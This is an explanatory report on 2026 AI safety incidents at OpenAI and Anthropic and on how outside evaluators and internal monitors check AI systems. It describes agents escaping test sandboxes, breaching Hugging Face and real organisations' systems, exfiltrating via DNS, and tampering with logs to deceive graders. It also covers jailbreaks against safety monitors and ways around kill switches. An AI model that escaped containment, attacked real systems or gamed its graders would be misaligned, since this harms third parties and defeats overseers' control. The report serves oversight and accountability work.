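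On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought the store down, and the next day responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but it kept the setup that made the store a possible route to the internet. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

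Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI largely accepts this, though it stresses that this judgment benefits from hindsight. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the agents' messages were.

The test's unsolved tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were apparently much more likely to look for a way round a task when they could not solve it.

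In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI supplies with its coding product reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. That is encouraging for customers, but the research environment where the failure happened lacked those protections.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

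The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public registry's security system removed it.

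The earliest incidents happened in April, so they went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about them, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account. The evidence was in the transcripts throughout, and Anthropic found it within a day of starting to look.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Reading a random 1% of the runs would have given reviewers about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06). Reading 10% would have raised that only to about 47%.

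Anthropic also admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A wrong setting was therefore enough to expose real organisations. Nobody had verified that the sandbox was closed, the prompt set no limits on where Claude could search, and there was no monitor to stop the run.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, it also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness in its models. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that a system was real, while Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but concluded otherwise. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

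### OpenAI's September failure

By September, OpenAI had much better monitoring, but it still had trouble stopping a run. An agent in training consulted an outside chatbot by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours, until someone ended it by hand.

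OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to a company statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff who received a severe alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

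OpenAI then paused its most advanced training and tested its own containment by attacking it before resuming on 1 October. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this was the second such pause in three months.

The companies do not use the auditors' terms in these accounts, so the third column of the table is an interpretation.

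| Failure | Control | Design or operation | How someone discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Refusals and misuse detection in Claude | Design: each request looked legitimate by itself | Anthropic's detection, after sustained activity | Unknown |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Isolation of agents from the internet | Design: a permitted service offered a way out | Hugging Face caught the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 12 days from the agents' return to the internet until OpenAI made the link |
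| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Response to warning signs | Operation: staff saw signs but let the runs continue | OpenAI's investigation of the breach | 55 days from the first internet access through the package store until OpenAI made the link |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Closed test environment at Irregular | Operation: the connection was open | Review of old transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incidents |
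| OpenAI, September 2026 | DNS filtering | Probably operation: a configuration error | Live monitor | Up to 15 minutes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automatic stop | Operation: the run continued | Staff saw that it was still running | About 2.5 hours until someone stopped it |

### The limits of live monitoring

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and let the run continue, and in September they hesitated. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training environments. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false positives, a habit people develop when most alarms are false.

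They may also have little time. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator-level control across several computer clusters in under 13 hours. A delay of two and a half hours is about a fifth of that time.

A monitor also has to cover the right activity. OpenAI had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly when employees used the models for coding, and less in research. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026, but in that effort it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. eWeek reports that OpenAI estimates continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. That gives a company a reason to monitor only a sample.

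The model must also be unable to erase or alter the records. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to do this to their own logs to deceive the automatic grader. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

### Repairs that a company can test

Both companies have since made repairs, and each repair is a control that may also fail. Anthropic now wants testers to verify before every cyber evaluation that the sandbox is closed. It also wants them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each challenge has a solution. An auditor could test the sandbox check by deliberately leaving a connection open in a few sandboxes and counting how many the testers find. Records of the checks would show whether they happen before every run.

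Anthropic also built a classifier to detect escape attempts, aggressive probing of a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the hesitation that delayed OpenAI in September, but it also means that each false positive ends a legitimate test. Replaying the six runs from Irregular would be a sensible minimum test, though Anthropic would also need attacks the classifier's builders had not seen.

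The rules for outside testers apply to any organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Besides the checks above, they require live monitoring and a clear statement of which systems the model may attack. Testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. These rules might have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but a tester's promise to follow them doesn't show that it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, also reported an accident in August, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it had deliberately been given access.

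OpenAI removed the package store from the affected research environment, a more thorough fix than patching another vulnerability. It now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work. The probes will provide direct evidence of operating effectiveness, which was missing before July.

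OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case, in which employees' limited use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows entire sessions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than had been caught originally, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. The company chose the cases and graded the misses itself.

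### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every job that uses a model must obtain an identification number, and jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each time a job asks a model for output, the software running the model first checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if a monitor or researcher has ordered the job to stop.

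OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers write and constantly change the code for their own experiments, and a stop button in that code might not work when someone needs it. If Control Room breaks down, the system denies all requests. According to The Insider, this default was already active for research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

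The model's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop, because the system stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. That is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide whether to give the order. In September, staff were unsure whether to give one, and a faster switch would not have resolved their uncertainty. It would have helped if the monitor had sent the order itself, as OpenAI's monitors can now do in serious cases.

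Control Room also stops only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may continue without receiving further output. A program that an agent had already installed on another company's computer could presumably also keep running until someone removed it.

The obvious way to bypass the system is to run a model without registering the job. According to Diario TI, OpenAI uses agents and ordinary software to search continuously for such jobs. An auditor could test all three features fairly easily by ordering harmless jobs to stop and timing how long they take, switching off Control Room to see whether requests fail, and starting an unregistered job to see how soon the search finds it.

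### What outsiders have verified

Outsiders have verified few of these repairs. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in the package store and validate the patches, which gives outside confirmation of a narrow repair. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in, helped validate OpenAI's understanding of the incident, which is different from testing the new defences.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the period to be covered as 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs of May and June. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that independent researchers should also examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures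 would address the root causes.

CIOL reports that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Anthropic announced in July that METR would review the company's three incidents with access to all the transcripts. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the review was still only planned at the end of August, though Anthropic had already restarted its cyber tests with outside partners.

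## What outside evaluators found when they checked the same controls

An outside check reveals most about a company's own testing when the company has already tested the same safeguard. If outsiders find nothing new, either the internal tests were thorough or the outsiders lacked time or access. If they find serious faults within a few weeks, the company's staff were missing something, and the kind of fault may show why. Since 2025, government testers and independent researchers have found faults in several safeguards that OpenAI was also testing.

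### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse websites and operate a computer for a customer. OpenAI tested the system's security internally and also gave early access to a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI used that access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half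 the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time, although each attempt might also raise an alarm.

CAISI's contribution was to combine expertise in software security with expertise in testing model behaviour. A software security team working alone might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a team that tested only the model's behaviour would probably not have looked for them. A company whose red teams each cover one specialism could easily miss such flaws too. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, so OpenAI already had at least one of the tools it needed to find them.

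### The UK institute and biological safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, covering both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's own tests at the time involved more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also recruited 16 researchers with relevant PhDs to test ChatGPT Agent, and that 16 of the 110 attacks they submitted exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

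The institute also gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, including reports of configuration faults that let content bypass moderation. Others led it to fix how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers. Because all this testing overlapped in time, outsiders can't tell how many of the faults OpenAI would have found without help.

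The institute had much better access than an ordinary attacker. It could read OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, so it could see why a monitor had let something through. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. It found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems both by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI then used the jailbreaks to measure its improvements.

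The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, universal attacks on the full system were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably detect a malicious user trying to develop such an attack, and that the user would eventually lose their account.

That is plausible, but the exercise did not test it, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute. The flags also appeared while the testers were developing their attacks. Someone who got a finished attack from another person might set off far fewer, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts. In a better test of the whole system, skilled attackers would use ordinary accounts with the bans left on, and the evaluators would record how far they got.

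The institute's closeness to OpenAI also made its assessment less independent. It had spent months helping to improve the safeguards, so it was partly judging its own work when it concluded that they had improved. An auditor would normally avoid that position, though a more distant tester would probably have found fewer faults.

In 2024, the US and UK institutes, under earlier names, jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety* reports that jailbreaks drew "answers that should have been prevented", which the testers described as consistent with existing research. This weakness was already widely known, unlike the one CAISI later discovered in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had missed.

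### Evaluation from outside the building

Most outside evaluators have had less access than the UK institute. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent laboratories test early versions of its models with their own methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports the laboratories' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company chooses which findings are relevant.

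In a later evaluation, OpenAI kept control over what the evaluator could publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't check whether OpenAI's review changed anything of substance.

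METR had already tried a broader approach with several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and information about how it used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote the public report itself after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases, because a model can do harm inside a company before the public hears of it.

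### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. This pilot was separate from the two organisations' investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

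They found several new vulnerabilities that could have let an agent avoid monitoring or act beyond its restrictions.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers also estimated that 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring. A monitor that caught 95% of the misbehaviour in the qualifying traffic would catch between 71% and 89% of all misbehaviour if it were spread evenly, and less if agents misbehaved more in the unmonitored part.

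The estimate may not contradict OpenAI's claim to monitor "most" settings, since the researchers assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. But an outside estimate, even one with a wide range, is more useful than "most" because OpenAI can be held to it next time.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI's statement covered only production safeguards, so it is unclear what the company did about any flaws elsewhere. Checking the patches would have taken little work compared with finding the flaws, since the evaluators could have repeated their own attacks.

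OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions on their own, so readers can't tell whether anything is missing. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators explained that they had not meant the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent. That is reasonable for a first attempt at giving outsiders access, and both organisations expected more transparency in future.

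### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in every leading AI company with "ongoing, employee-like access", Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged similar access, and the White House accord soon added a broader promise of independent assessment.

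Anthropic began with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In October, Anthropic brought in six METR employees and gave them company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Access to staff |
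|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second assessment, of monitoring, may follow | Unclear | None listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
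| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Unclear | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment and tests of safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Announced as direct contact with employees |

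(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

METR has a much wider remit at Anthropic, where it can examine how the company manages risk, than at OpenAI, where it may set its own priorities but only within one training run. OpenAI's first assessments all concern alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. None covers the classifiers and account checks meant to stop customers getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, so OpenAI's claims about those safeguards will get no new outside check in this phase.

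Anthropic has invited outsiders to look at that area, though with less access than METR has. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Faculty's work will include testing safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. A month later, METR was still the only evaluator with that level of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

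### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics argue that OpenAI's terms are far from what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access and only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

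Under the rules for Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An unapproved engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week would have to do it with OpenAI's knowledge. Apollo could publish the fact only if it established it independently, for example from logs, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

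Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) In October, METR had said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

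Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a start, but objects that none covers an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro quotes a list that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

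Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators may need information a company regards as crucial intellectual property to judge a risk. Companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which is plausible because METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. A detailed account of a weak safeguard could also help an attacker.

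Even so, the critics are right that OpenAI's terms don't meet the pledge. Most employees don't need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to, and they don't leave after six weeks. Secrecy can justify withholding some files, but it is a weaker reason for choosing which staff an evaluator may ask whether a monitor was running. Anthropic instead withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR, and lets METR's staff work fairly freely with the rest.

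Reuters reported earlier in October that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Anthropic's arrangement is too new to have proved much. METR has since published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which NPR reports has caused concern in the field. This is some evidence that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but the assessment covered the pace of development, not the strength of Anthropic's safeguards.

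### Payment and publication

An evaluator with excellent access may still hesitate to criticise a client. On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find.

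| Arrangement | Who pays | Other business ties | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Two reports. OpenAI may seek redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, which takes no money from AI companies | Critics point to ties with Anthropic's investors and staff | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
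| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | As above | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Helps businesses and governments deploy AI | More limited than METR's for now |

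Accenture is the hardest evaluator to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic pays it directly, and because Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, it benefits when they trust the models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, which would make the relationship valuable to both. Anthropic concedes that funding should eventually come from governments or a pool of contributors. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators. This might make Accenture less dependent on one client, but it could also give Accenture a reason to please several AI companies.

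METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question its independence. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, because Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug their training. That could well make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about them.

The right to dispute a redaction is probably the most valuable of the publishing terms, because it lets an evaluator tell readers that the company removed evidence for a finding, and that the evaluator disagrees, without revealing the evidence. The METR and Redwood pilot did not include this right. Anthropic plans to give it to its top two tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, whose review bears most directly on safeguards against biological weapons, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's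 approval to publish.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale that makes it easier to compare such arrangements. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident people can reasonably be in an audit's conclusions. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but should be able to detect an attempt to deceive them at the highest.

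| Level | Length | What it can reveal | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
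| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible and stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and their organisations would gain work if companies adopted its recommendations.

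At AAL-2, auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether it ran them as described, and would confirm that the models and systems they are testing are the ones customers use. In auditors' terms, these checks extend the audit from design effectiveness to operating effectiveness.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 well, because METR tested one model through an interface and relied partly on OpenAI's written answers. The UK institute's technical access was closer to AAL-2, since it lasted for months and the institute could switch off parts of the system. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the institute reviewed release decisions or interviewed staff across the company, as an AAL-2 auditor would.

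The METR and Redwood pilot is harder to classify because the evaluators' access to source code went beyond AAL-1, but they worked for only three weeks, examined one system and accepted OpenAI's word about the repairs. Transluce's six-week evaluation looks like AAL-1. Apollo's four-month evaluation, with access to training data and monitoring records, has some features of AAL-2, but Apollo lacks the wide access to staff that the level requires.

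METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 as a whole, and could reach it if METR uses its access to repeat internal tests and examine how the company makes decisions. AAL-3 requires that auditors have full access to all models and may examine any system, process or decision. METR's arrangement falls short of that because it excludes model architecture and customer data. Accenture would fail AAL-3 because that level also requires funding from someone other than the company under audit.

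### What outsiders still can't see

Access doesn't help outside evaluators much if they don't have time to use it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic's own review of its cyber evaluations covered 141,006 test runs. At ten minutes per run, six people working 40-hour weeks would need almost two years to read them all.

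Evaluators therefore need AI to read for them, which raises the same problems as automated graders. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack delegated much of their analysis to AI agents and warned that the agents had far worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. An embedded team could check a sample by hand, but it would have the same difficulty Anthropic had in finding six bad runs among thousands.

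Outside evaluators mostly can't see live customer traffic. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, and OpenAI's new assessments concentrate on training and internal use. This protects customers' privacy, but readers depend on the companies for any estimate of how much real misuse gets past the safeguards. An evaluator could test coverage without reading anyone's conversations by opening ordinary accounts on every route to a model, sending requests that a classifier ought to block, and recording which ones reach the classifier. The configuration faults that the UK institute found suggest that this would be worth doing regularly.

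Evaluators' findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, according to Brundage and colleagues. They suggest that audit reports state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions change. By that standard, the coverage estimate from the July pilot had expired before the public read it, and only a new measurement could show how much of OpenAI's agent traffic the expanded system reaches.

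## Pressure on the people who check from inside

Outside evaluators need employees to explain a company's records and tell them what is missing. Internal reviewers need colleagues to admit that a safeguard isn't working, and in both cases the people they depend on can lose their jobs. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

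### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it and was trying to get several companies to keep their AI systems open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had signed a public letter, along with staff at other AI companies, that called for slower development.

All three wanted to protect a safeguard in which a monitor reads the reasoning that many models write out before they act, looking for signs of misbehaviour. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that the researchers had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide the reasoning, and discussed it with a board member and a senior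 executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt the proposal with company secrets removed.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three at simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

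The researchers published a letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says the letter was addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they were not the source of the leak and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives. They urged OpenAI to let in outside evaluators as promised, keep its models open to monitoring and let its safety researchers keep talking to outsiders.

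OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. The company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
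|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | No | Yes, and an investigation confirmed it | Disputed |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For their safety work and contacts with outsiders | For a breach of trust | Disputed |
| Did the use of Signal matter? | Balesni and Korbak say leaders cited the disappearing messages | Staff had no approval to use it, but it was not the sole reason | Agreed in part |
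| Did Wang's access to an executive's email matter? | OpenAI gave it as the reason. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem | Disputed |
| What exactly did each of them do wrong? | OpenAI never told them in writing | Individual employment matters are private | Unknown |

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could have found a real breach of its rules and punished it more severely because it considered the researchers troublesome. To test this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had used Signal or discussed technical work with outsiders. If they kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more plausible.

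All three were outspoken, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt. People in such jobs have more chances than their colleagues to disclose something they shouldn't, and they are more likely to have strong views on safety. So a company that enforced its rules fairly might still dismiss a disproportionate number of them.

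The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because no one can now check them for evidence that Korbak did or didn't leak anything. He says using such messages is basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals may have frightened other staff. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Employees who hear this and don't know how much contact is too much may avoid talking to such organisations at all.

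The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz thinks these rules will be an early test of the company's intentions, because OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's other requests whether or not it meant to carry them out. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo Research are at least clear, though they restrict contact with staff it hasn't approved. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to break with METR, but it signed a narrow agreement with METR instead.

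### One team or several owners

In August, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

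Both sides accept that different people now lead the work on different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. It matters more whether anyone has the time, staff and authority to compare those people's conclusions, and neither account makes that clear.

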